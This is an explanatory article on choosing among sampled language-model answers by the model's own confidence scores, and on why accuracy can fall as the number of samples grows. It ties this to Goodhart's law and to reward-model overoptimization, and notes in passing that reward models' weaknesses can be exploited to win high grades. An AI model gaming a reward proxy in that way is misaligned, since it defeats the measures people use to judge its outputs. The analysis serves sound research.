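# How choosing answers by a model's own confidence fails as the number of samples grows

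## How a model's confidence is used to choose among sampled answers

When a language model has produced several answers to the same question, confidence selection picks the one that scores highest under the model's own probabilities. It uses no answer key, test suite or second model. It is a form of test-time scaling, which uses extra computation to answer a question instead of to train a better model.

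"Confidence" here means a score calculated from numbers the model already computes to write the answer, rather than the model's reply when asked how sure it is.

### Many samples, one answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The model that writes the answers is called the *generator*, and each complete output is a *sample*.

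The same question can get different answers because the generator draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If it gives "17" a probability of 0.3 as the first token and "Six" a probability of 0.2, some samples will start with "17" and others with "Six", and the rest of each answer depends on that start. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before the draw. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes the randomness, so repeated samples give the same answer.

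Asking many times turns out to be worth a lot. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, let a coding model attempt each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, up to 250 times. *Single-sample accuracy* (also called pass@1), the share of individual samples that are correct, was 15.9%. *Coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, reached 56%. To estimate coverage at some smaller number of samples $k$, they draw $N$ samples for a problem, count the $C$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random handful of $k$ contains at least one of them:

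$$1-\binom{N-C}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

If 2 of 10 samples are correct, a random 5 of them include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Coverage is the average of this probability over all problems.

For software bugs, a test suite can find the working patch among 250 attempts, so success depends almost entirely on coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct. Math word problems have no test suite, so a selection method has to choose one answer from many conflicting ones. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples per problem on MATH, a set of competition problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best common selection method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

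The best known choosing rule is the *majority vote*: return the final answer that occurs most often. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it for reasoning problems under the name self-consistency. If $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are the final answers of the $N$ samples, the vote returns

$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1(a_i=a),$$

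where the indicator $\mathbb 1$ is one when the sample ends in answer $a$ and zero otherwise. The reasoning that led to each answer plays no part. Their idea was that a hard problem usually has several correct routes, all of which end in the same place, while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples from Google's PaLM-540B, the vote scored 74.4% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, against 56.5% for greedy decoding.

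How much a better rule could add beyond the vote depends on the questions. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled a small reasoning model 16 times per problem and measured all three quantities:

| | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Single-sample accuracy | 78.6% | 86.2% |
| Majority vote of 16 | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Coverage at 16 | 92.5% | 98.0% |

On MATH500 the vote leaves half a point on the table. On GSM8K it leaves seven.

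### Scores made from the probability of the chosen tokens

Confidence selection replaces the vote count with a score $s$ for each sample and returns the sample with the highest one:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y_1,\dots,y_N}s(y_i\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question. Everything then turns on $s$, and researchers have tried many versions. Write an output as tokens $y_1,\dots,y_n$ and let $p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$ be the probability the generator gave to token $y_i$ after the question and the earlier tokens. The *total log-probability* is

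$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

This is the logarithm of the probability of producing the exact output, word for word. Logarithms of probabilities are never above zero, so every extra token either lowers the total or, at best, leaves it where it was. *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022) lists this tendency to favor short outputs as a practical problem and takes the standard remedy, dividing by the number of tokens. That gives the *average log-probability*,

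$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

Many papers instead report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to minus this average. Lower perplexity means higher average log-probability, so ranking by negative perplexity gives the same order.

Both scores look only at the token the software happened to draw. *Negative entropy* looks at the whole set of probabilities from which it drew. With $V$ tokens in the vocabulary,

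$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\log p(j\mid x,y_{<i}).$$

It is zero when one token has all the probability and becomes more negative as the probability spreads out.

These three measures capture different things, as an invented example shows. Suppose the question is "What is 17 × 6?" (the answer is 102), and the generator's first token is "112" with probability 0.5, "17" with probability 0.3, or "Six" with probability 0.2. At every later position, only two tokens are possible. Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 in output A, 0.9 and 0.1 in B, and 0.95 and 0.05 in C. In A and B, the generator always samples the more likely of the two. In C, it samples the less likely token once, and that token is the wrong number "92".

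| Output | Probabilities of the drawn tokens | Total log-prob. | Average log-prob. | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "112." | 0.5, 0.8 | **−0.92** | −0.46 | −0.77 |
| B: "17 × 6 = 102" | 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −1.63 | **−0.33** | −0.47 |
| C: "Six 17s make 92." | 0.2, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.95 | −4.76 | −0.95 | **−0.36** |

For A, the total is log 0.5 + log 0.8 = −0.69 − 0.22, and the average is half of that. The entropy of the opening choice is 1.03 for all three outputs because they share the question. A's second position has an entropy of 0.50, so its average entropy is (1.03 + 0.50) / 2. The other rows are calculated the same way.

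Each score picks a different winner. A wins on the total because it is short. B wins on the average. C wins on negative entropy, although it contains a one-in-twenty slip, because negative entropy depends on how concentrated the probabilities were before the draw and is blind to which token came out. (The numbers are made up, so B's being the correct one says nothing in favor of the average.)

### Self-certainty and its relatives

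Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that also uses the whole vocabulary but weighs it differently. *Self-certainty* measures how far the generator's probabilities lie from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

$$-\frac{1}{nV}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\big(V\cdot p(j\mid x,y_{<i})\big)$$

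In technical terms this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the generator's, averaged over positions. It is zero for uniform probabilities and has no upper limit. It could not go into the table above, because a single token with probability zero makes it infinite. (A softmax never gives exactly zero, so real generators avoid this.)

The inner sum counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that were very unlikely to be chosen. Self-certainty therefore largely measures how close to zero the generator puts the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which is somewhat different from how strongly it favors one token. With a vocabulary of four tokens, for example, probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a self-certainty of 2.08, while probabilities of 0.7, 0.298, 0.001 and 0.001 give 2.46. The second distribution scores higher because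 two of its tokens are nearly impossible, even though it favors its top token much less. Negative entropy ranks the first distribution higher (−0.17 against −0.62).

A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of entries or more, and storing all their probabilities at each position is a nuisance. A common shortcut keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, a method usually shortened to DeepConf, define the confidence at position $i$ as

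$$c_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p_i^{(j)},$$

where $p_i^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest probability at that position. The minus sign can look backwards. When one token takes nearly everything, the runners-up get tiny probabilities with very negative logarithms, so $c_i$ comes out high. If $k$ covered the whole vocabulary, the average of $c_i$ would equal self-certainty plus a constant, and Fu and colleagues in fact use the name self-certainty for their average too. Mallappa uses $k=20$.

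Some commercial models also limit access to log-probabilities. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning, reports that OpenAI's interface gave the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o, while Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5 and several reasoning models gave none. Access has since improved somewhat. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (Kong, Hui and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini among the closed models that provide log-probabilities.

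An average over a long output can also hide a local drop in confidence, because a few thousand routine tokens outweigh the passage where the reasoning went wrong. DeepConf therefore averages $c_i$ over a sliding window of, say, 2,048 tokens, and scores an output by its lowest window average, by the mean of the lowest tenth of its window averages, or by the average over its last 2,048 tokens. The argument for using only the last tokens is that long reasoning often deteriorates toward the end, where the answer is. An output shorter than the window has only one window, so its score is the plain average. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) instead averages the probabilities of the least likely tenth of individual tokens, on the grounds that most of the rest are generic filler.

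DeepConf normally discards low-scoring samples and takes a weighted vote among the rest, rather than returning the single top-scoring sample. Its published accuracies therefore don't measure confidence selection, although the same scores can be used for either method.

### Why anyone expects this to work

Choosing answers by confidence relies on the hypothesis that a model is, on average, more confident in its correct samples than in its incorrect ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why a model might hold good answers that it seldom produces. Finding the most probable output is computationally intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given output is easy. Drawing several samples and keeping the most probable one exploits this difference, and should give a better answer than an ordinary sample if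 probable answers tend to be good.

There is decent evidence that models are, on average, more confident in correct answers than in incorrect ones. Huang and colleagues compared the total log-probabilities of correct and incorrect outputs across a range of models and tasks. For every pairing of model and task they examined, the share of correct outputs above any given threshold was at least as large as the share of incorrect ones. Kang and colleagues found higher mean self-certainty among correct answers to fairly hard MATH problems, and Kong and colleagues found the same kind of gap in programs written by GPT-OSS-120B. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex, had already reported that choosing the program with the highest average log-probability beats choosing one at random, while choosing the one with the highest total can do slightly worse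 than random.

But the comparisons of correct with incorrect outputs pool answers to different questions, which makes the score look more useful for choosing than it is. Suppose the generator always gets an easy question right with a score of 9 and always gets a hard one wrong with a score of 5. The pooled correct answers score much higher, but the score can't help choose an answer because all the samples for each question tie. Confidence selection needs good *within-question ranking*, meaning that correct samples score above incorrect samples for the same question. Mallappa measured the chance that a random correct sample outscores a random incorrect one for the same problem, which would be 0.5 for a random score. DeepConf's weakest-window score gave 0.585 on MATH500 and 0.625 on GSM8K, and Mallappa attributes most of that small edge to output length. Wang and colleagues had earlier found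 that PaLM-540B's length-normalized probabilities were so similar across samples that weighting the votes by them changed almost nothing. They concluded that the model did not distinguish very well between its correct and incorrect solutions.

Confidence is used mainly because it takes little extra computation. The generator computes the probabilities while writing, so scoring a sample takes only a few additions. The usual alternative is a reward model, a separate network trained to grade answers. Kang and colleagues point out that a reward model often needs as many parameters as the generator, and that its weaknesses can be exploited to get high grades for outputs that aren't good.

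Confidence can also be used when majority voting is uninformative. Two correct programs for the same task rarely match character for character, and neither do two good essays. If all 64 samples differ, each gets one vote, and majority voting amounts to picking at random. A confidence score can still rank them. For code and other free-form output, it may be the only selection rule that takes little compute, and using it there usually means trusting the single top-scoring sample with no vote to fall back on.

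Correct answers can have higher confidence on average even when the most confident answer is wrong. Suppose six samples answer one question. Three are correct and score 9 each, and three are wrong and score 4, 5 and 12. The correct samples have the higher mean, 9 against 7, and a correct sample outscores a wrong one in six of the nine possible pairings, which is better than anything in Mallappa's figures for DeepConf. Confidence selection still returns the wrong answer that scored 12, because it uses only the highest score. Drawing more samples could make the highest-scoring answer more likely to be correct, or it could mostly add more wrong answers with high scores.

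## What happens to the highest score as samples are added

The kind of sample that gets the highest score depends on how many the generator draws. With three or four samples, the highest-scoring one is fairly ordinary, but with a thousand it is roughly a one-in-a-thousand sample. The average scores of correct and wrong samples give little information about samples that rare.

Rare outputs also become likely with enough samples. If a generator produces a certain kind of output once in 200 samples, the chance of getting at least one among $N$ samples is $1-0.995^N$. That is 0.5% for one sample, 27% for 64 and 99.4% for 1,024.

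### When one output in 200 outranks the correct ones

Suppose that 50% of a generator's samples for some question are correct, 49.5% are ordinary wrong answers, and 0.5% are degenerate, such as one phrase repeated over and over. Suppose also that the confidence score puts every degenerate sample above every correct one, and every correct sample above every ordinary wrong one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

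Confidence selection then returns a correct answer when the $N$ samples include no degenerate one and at least one correct one. The chance of no degenerate sample is $0.995^N$. This still includes the cases in which all $N$ samples are ordinary wrong answers, which have probability $0.495^N$, so the accuracy is

$$0.995^N-0.495^N.$$

| Samples (N) | 1 | 4 | 7 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
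| Accuracy | 50% | 92% | 96% | 92% | 73% | 28% | 0.6% |

The early gain comes from the second term. By N = 7, the chance that every sample is an ordinary wrong answer is below 1%, so further samples can barely improve accuracy, but each one adds another chance of a degenerate output. Making such outputs rarer delays the fall in accuracy but doesn't prevent it. If one sample in 200 is degenerate, accuracy drops below 50% near N = 140, and at one in 2,000 it does so near N = 1,400.

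This score ranks samples within a question very well by the usual measure. A random correct sample outscores a random wrong one 99% of the time, far more often than Mallappa found for DeepConf. At large N, the remaining 1% of comparisons is still enough to make choosing the highest-scoring sample fail.

The same reasoning works for any score. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the accuracy of picking the top scorer, provided that the samples for a question are independent. Sort the scores into ordered bins. Let $r_b$ be the share of samples that fall in bin $b$, $c_b$ the share that fall in bin $b$ and are correct, and $R_b$ the share that fall in bin $b$ or lower. With ties broken at random, the accuracy is

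$$P_N=\sum_b\left(R_b^N-R_{b-1}^N\right)\frac{c_b}{r_b}.$$

$R_b^N$ is the chance that all $N$ samples land in bin $b$ or lower, so the difference in parentheses is the chance that the highest-scoring sample lands in bin $b$. The fraction is the share of samples in that bin that are correct. As $N$ grows, the difference shrinks to zero for every bin except the highest, and accuracy approaches the share of correct samples in the highest bin. In the invented example, the highest of the three bins contains no correct samples, so accuracy approaches zero.

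A benchmark averages accuracy over many questions, which can hide a collapse on some of them. Suppose a tenth of the questions behave like the example, and on the rest, half the samples are correct and correct samples always score higher than wrong ones. Benchmark accuracy is then about 99% at N = 7 and 90% at N = 1,024. The decline looks mild, but on a tenth of the questions the chosen answer has gone from nearly always right to nearly always wrong.

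### When the scores form two overlapping bell curves

The fall can also happen without a separate class of broken outputs, if wrong answers have more variable scores than correct ones.

Suppose half the samples are correct and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. If wrong scores are normal with mean 0 and the same standard deviation, then the odds that a sample with score $y$ is correct are

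$$e^{0.5y-0.125}.$$

Each extra point of score multiplies the odds by about 1.65, however high the score already is. Adding samples raises the highest score, so it always helps.

Now give the wrong scores a standard deviation of 1.3 and change nothing else. The odds become

$$1.3\,e^{-(y-0.5)^2/2+y^2/3.38}.$$

A sample's chance of being correct peaks at 61%, at a score of about 1.22. It drops to 50% at a score of 2.70 and keeps falling after that, because at high enough scores the wider curve, which is the one for incorrect samples, is always higher, whatever the two averages are.

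The table below gives the median of the highest score for each N, and the chance that a sample with that score is correct.

| N | Equal spread: median top score | Chance correct | Wrong scores wider: median top score | Chance correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 60% | 1.21 | 61% |
| 16 | 2.03 | 71% | 2.23 | 56% |
| 64 | 2.62 | 77% | 2.89 | 47% |
| 256 | 3.11 | 81% | 3.46 | 36% |
| 1,024 | 3.55 | 84% | 3.98 | 25% |

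The actual accuracy is the average of this chance over all possible values of the highest score, and it is within about three points of the figures shown.

With three samples, the two cases are almost indistinguishable. The usual ranking measure, how often a random correct sample outscores a random wrong one, is also similar, at 64% with equal spreads and 62% with unequal ones. So a ranking figure like Mallappa's doesn't indicate whether accuracy will rise steadily or fall to half its starting value as samples are added.

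A sample wins by outscoring the other $N-1$, so its chance of winning rises with its score. If, for every threshold, the share of correct samples scoring above it is at least as large as the share of wrong samples scoring above it, then a correct sample is at least as likely to win as a wrong one. Under this condition, the accuracy of selection can still rise and fall as $N$ grows, but it can't drop below the accuracy of taking one sample at random.

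Huang and colleagues found this pattern for total log-probability in outputs pooled across questions, but the guarantee requires it within each question. The pattern must also hold at the very highest scores, where a violation is hard to spot. In the example with degenerate outputs, the violation involves one wrong sample in a hundred.

Whether the highest-scoring sample tends to be correct can depend on the task, so it has to be measured. Iyengar tested Weaver, a system that combines the scores of many outside graders, on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Choosing the highest-scoring answer among 4 to 64 samples gave 86–93% accuracy on competition math. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave about 43%, while picking at random from the answers that a single AI judge accepted gave 46–49%.

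### The most probable output and the most probable answer

With unlimited samples, choosing by any confidence score selects the highest-scoring output that the generator can produce. For total log-probability, this is the *sequence mode*, the single complete output with the highest probability. Majority vote instead converges to the *answer mode*, the final answer with the highest total probability over all the reasoning paths that lead to it, because each answer's share of the votes approaches that total as $N$ grows.

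The most probable answer can differ from the answer reached by the most probable path. Suppose a generator can reach the correct answer by 100 different paths, each with probability 0.5%, and one wrong path has probability 3%. The remaining 47% is spread over less probable paths to many other wrong answers. The correct answer has a total probability of 50%, so the vote selects it. But the wrong path is six times as probable as any single correct path, so selection by total log-probability returns it whenever it appears among the samples.

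The accuracy of selection by total log-probability here is $0.97^N-0.47^N$, because it succeeds when the N samples include at least one correct path and do not include the 3% path. That is 50% at N = 1, 84% at N = 4 and 14% at N = 64. The wrong path could be fluent reasoning with few alternative wordings, while the correct solution can vary at every step, so the example does not depend on degenerate text.

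The number of samples needed to reach the sequence mode depends on its probability $q$. The chance of drawing it at least once in $N$ samples is $1-(1-q)^N$, so $N$ has to be on the order of $1/q$. In the example, 100 samples include the 3% path with 95% probability. Huang and colleagues prove that a method that can only draw samples and compute their probabilities needs on the order of $1/q$ samples in the worst case. If the sequence mode has a probability above one half, greedy decoding finds it without sampling.

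For long reasoning, $1/q$ is very large. An output of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so finding it would take on the order of a billion samples. A run with 64 or 1,024 samples therefore usually won't come close to the sequence mode if the mode is a long solution, but it can reach the mode quickly if it is a short output.

As samples are added, the outputs chosen by average log-probability and by self-certainty approach their own limits, which may not be the most probable sequence. A long output can have the highest average log-probability if nearly every token in it had a probability close to 1.

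### Goodhart's law and the curve for learned reward models

Researchers have studied the same rise and fall with scores from reward models, usually under the name Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy. In machine learning, the measure is a *proxy*, a score that stands in for what people want. A *Goodhart curve* is a plot in which the proxy keeps rising as selection gets stronger, while the true goal rises and then falls.

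Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured such curves. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been expensive, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges and called its scores the gold reward. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they drew many samples per prompt, kept the one that the proxy scored highest, and recorded its gold reward. For this best-of-N selection, the gain in gold reward followed

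$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each proxy. The curve rises from zero, peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and is back where it started at twice that distance.

The variable $d$ is a measure of how hard the selection pushes. It is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected outputs and the generator's ordinary samples. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues computed the divergence as

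$$\mathrm{KL}=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This gives 3.2 nats at N = 64 and 5.9 at N = 1,024 (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms). Selection pressure grows slowly, since sixteen times as many samples raise $d$ only from 1.8 to 2.4.

The formula gives the maximum possible divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper bound from the fact that selection can return only outputs that the generator has drawn. An output that already has a probability of 0.5 can become at most twice as likely. Ties also lower the divergence. In the example with degenerate outputs, every sample of one kind has the same score, and the divergence at N = 64 is 1.4 nats instead of 3.2.

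Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve after seeing data up to N = 1,000, then found that it also fit new data up to N = 60,000, at least for their reward models. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so heavy selection harmed their results less. Using a larger generator barely changed where the peak occurred.

They think the $\beta$ term comes mostly from what they call extremal Goodhart, in which samples with very high scores no longer resemble the ones the proxy learned from, and features that used to go with quality stop doing so. For example, a reward model that learned to favor longer answers will keep favoring them after the extra length has stopped helping. They don't attribute the fall to random noise in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selection partly favors samples whose noise happens to be high, but the expected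 gold reward still rises with the proxy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. They trained the proxy on $M$ preference comparisons, varying $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that selection could reach grew very slowly with $M$, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$.

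They also prove that if true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, no selection rule with a divergence of $K$ can raise the average by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Going from 64 to 1,024 samples raises this limit from 2.5 to 3.4 standard deviations, even if the score measures quality perfectly.

Confidence selection is also a best-of-N rule, so the formula for the divergence still applies. The fitted curve may not, because it lets gold reward fall without limit, while accuracy can't go below zero. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen to match the peak at N = 7 in the degenerate example, the curve correctly predicts 73% at N = 64, but it predicts 46% at N = 256, where the true figure is 28%. Confidence also isn't fitted to preference data, so collecting more comparisons wouldn't move its peak.

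### What the tails decide

Other researchers have studied the more general question of which kinds of error make a proxy fail. They model the score as the true goal plus an error, and measure how the average value of the goal changes among samples that score above a threshold as the threshold rises. Adding samples has much the same effect as raising the threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call Goodhart's law *weak* when pushing the score higher is useless for the goal and *strong* when it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution (how quickly extreme errors become rare).

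An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls. Normal errors are light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) assume that the error is independent of the goal. They prove that if the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal grows without limit as selection strengthens. They also prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is heavier than the goal's, the average goal returns to its value without selection. This happens because the highest scores then come almost entirely from extreme errors, which are unrelated to quality.

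In the later paper *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that goal and error are independent. They add a *benign* case, in which the score's correlation with the goal fades among the top samples but the goal keeps improving. They prove that this happens when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. They also construct a strong case, in which the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small.

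| Assumptions | Average goal as the threshold rises | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Light-tailed error, independent of an unlimited goal | Grows without limit | Kwa and colleagues |
| Heavy-tailed error, independent of a lighter-tailed goal | Returns to its unselected average (weak) | Kwa and colleagues |
| Goal and error jointly normal, goal varies more | Grows without limit, correlation fades (benign) | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
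| Heavy-tailed error, largest when the goal is small | Falls to its minimum (strong) | Majka and El-Mhamdi |

Majka and El-Mhamdi summarize their results too broadly when they say that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if both tails are light. In their formula for the normal case, the average goal grows in proportion to $a+c$, where $a$ is the variance of the goal and $c$ is its covariance with the error. If the error varies more than the goal and is strongly negative when the goal is high, $a+c$ can be negative, and the average goal then falls without limit even though both are normally distributed. The assumption about variances excludes this case.

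Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample of their own. The goal is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with variance 4 when the goal lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then come from middling goals with large errors. (They state that the average goal goes to 0. It actually goes to 1, the top of the band, but either way it stops growing.)

When answers are either right or wrong, the goal takes only two values. If the error is independent of correctness, the scores of correct answers have the same distribution as those of wrong answers, shifted upward by a constant. Normal errors then give the equal-spread bell curves, where more samples always help. With heavy-tailed errors, the shift matters less and less at higher scores, so accuracy returns toward single-sample accuracy as samples are added. It can't fall below that level, because shifted scores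 satisfy the threshold condition given earlier. Accuracy can fall below it only if the error depends on correctness in a way that gives wrong samples the extreme scores, as happens with the wider bell curve and the degenerate outputs.

Dependence between error and quality probably matters more for confidence selection than heavy tails do. Total and average log-probability can't exceed zero, so neither can have a heavy upper tail in the strict sense, and the question becomes which outputs score closest to zero. Evidence from reward models is similar. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen the true reward fall when outputs were selected by proxy reward, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those proxies depended on quality.

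None of these theorems gives the value of N at which a particular generator's accuracy will start to fall. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that the optimization of general-purpose AI needs a fixed limit. The problem is milder for confidence selection, since anyone with a set of questions and an answer key can draw the samples and plot accuracy against N.

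Extrapolating from a small trial is much less safe. If one output in 200 is degenerate, a trial with 32 samples of a question has an 85% chance of containing none. Iyengar used trials with 2 to 6 attempts per software bug to try to predict the accuracy of top-score selection with up to 16 attempts. The exact formula, using score distributions estimated from those trials, was off by 3.3 percentage points on average. A simple curve fitted to the trial accuracies was off by 1.6.

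## Short, repetitive and unfinished outputs that score as confident

A confidence score based on total log-probability favors short outputs, while one based on average log-probability favors long outputs when their extra tokens are easy to predict. The easiest tokens to predict are often the ones that repeat earlier text.

Suppose one sample has 20 tokens with a log-probability of −0.3 each, and another has 200 tokens at −0.1 each. Their totals are −6 and −20, so total log-probability picks the short one. Their averages are −0.3 and −0.1, so average log-probability picks the long one. A third sample also starts with 200 tokens at −0.1 each, then repeats one sentence for 1,000 more tokens at −0.001 each until the software cuts it off. Its average is −0.0175, so average log-probability picks it over the other two.

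| Sample | Tokens | Total log-prob. | Average log-prob. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 20 | **−6** | −0.30 |
| Long answer | 200 | −20 | −0.10 |
| Long answer that falls into a loop | 1,200 | −21 | **−0.02** |

The looping sample easily has the higher average. The repetition also lowers the total only slightly, because 1,000 repeated tokens reduce it no more than 10 tokens of ordinary reasoning do. A careful 400-token solution averaging −0.1 per token would total −40, and the looping sample would score higher on both measures.

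Real outputs show a similar tendency. Kang and colleagues plotted several scores against length for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to LiveBench-Math, a set of math problems released after the model. Longer answers tended to score higher on every measure except self-certainty. But the plots pool the answers to all questions, so they don't establish that the longer of two answers to the same question scores higher.

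*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) also found that average log-probability rises with the length of reasoning outputs. Yet using it to choose training examples from a pool written by several models favored shorter outputs. The chosen outputs averaged about 9,800 tokens and the rejected ones 15,400. The length of the individual reasoning steps explains this result. One model, DS-Qwen-32B, wrote longer steps and had higher average log-probabilities than the other models at any output length, which outweighed the advantage of long outputs.

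In confidence selection, all the samples come from one generator, so differences between models don't matter. But step length can still vary between samples, so the average may be higher for reasoning laid out in a certain way, whether or not the reasoning is right.

### Empty translations

Machine translation researchers ran into the short-output problem years before anyone used confidence to choose among chatbot answers. Translation software usually looks for a probable output with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps the most probable at each step. A wider beam keeps more. According to the survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), Koehn and Knowles had found by 2017 that very wide beams made translations worse by favoring shorter ones.

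*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) used an exact search to find the most probable translations of 2,169 English news sentences under an English-to-German model. Adding a token can only lower a translation's total log-probability, so once the search has a finished translation, it can drop any partial one whose total is already lower.

Exact search, which finds the model's most probable translation, returned an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences. It scored 2.1 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search with a beam of 10 scored 30.3. A larger and better model still gave the empty translation the top score for 25.8% of sentences. For sentences longer than 40 tokens, the top-scoring translation was nearly always empty.

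Beam search gave good translations because it failed to find the model's most probable ones. A small number of samples protects confidence selection in the same way, because it is likely to miss the outputs with the highest confidence scores.

*Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019), a survey of the field, collects several explanations for why short translations can score higher than longer ones. One is that a model divides probability between stopping and continuing at each step, and can underestimate the combined probability of all the longer continuations. In the survey's example, a German translation of "Her husband is a former Tory councillor" gets a higher total score if it stops after "councillor" than if it goes on to mention the Tories.

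Stahlberg also describes how label smoothing, a common training technique that sets the target probability of each correct token slightly below 1, lowers the target probability of long translations more than short ones. If the target is 0.9 per token, the target probability of a correct translation is 59% at 5 tokens and 0.5% at 50.

In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that the most probable output can be bad even if the model has learned its training data perfectly. Their example is a scientific paper with $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts. Suppose a small share $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 bad outputs instead. Each good abstract then has probability $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$, and each bad output has probability $\epsilon/10$. Each bad output is therefore more probable than any good abstract unless $\epsilon$ is below about $7.9\times10^{-30}$.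 For a short sentence with only 20 good translations, that threshold rises to one third.

So the more ways there are to answer well, the less noise it takes to put a bad output on top. Yoshida and colleagues found the exact most probable output for several models, and the results fit this account:

| Model | Task | Share of inputs with an empty top output |
|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | Chinese–English translation | 57.7% |
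| GPT-2, tuned on stories | Story completion | 28.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | Following instructions | 70.7% |
| Alpaca (LLaMA-7B, tuned on instructions) | Following instructions | 16% |
| Guanaco (LLaMA-7B, tuned on conversations) | Following instructions | 7.7% |

The translation model's most probable output was empty more often for longer inputs. The probability of the empty output fell as inputs grew longer, but the probability of each good translation fell faster. When LLaMA's most probable output was not empty, the prompt was usually a factual question with a single answer. Alpaca's most probable response to 46 of 1,000 prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

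These models are old and small by current standards, and an exact search can find outputs that sampling would almost never produce. With 64 samples, the damage depends on how often the generator produces a short output.

### The likelihood trap

Some high-probability text is bad for reasons unrelated to length. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers judge text generated by a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The model continued passages from their first 20 words, and every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long. Total and average log-probability therefore rank these continuations identically, and no continuation can score higher by being shorter.

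The workers rated 100 continuations that covered a wide range of probabilities. Ratings generally rose with total log-probability up to −58.09, then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the *likelihood trap*. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74, while one that mostly copied the prompt had a log-probability of −14.

The most probable sequence can be very unlike the usual ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that almost never occurs, because nearly every set of 100 tosses has around 60 heads. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* gives a similar explanation for bad text, citing research in which searching for high-probability outputs often produced text outside the model's typical range.

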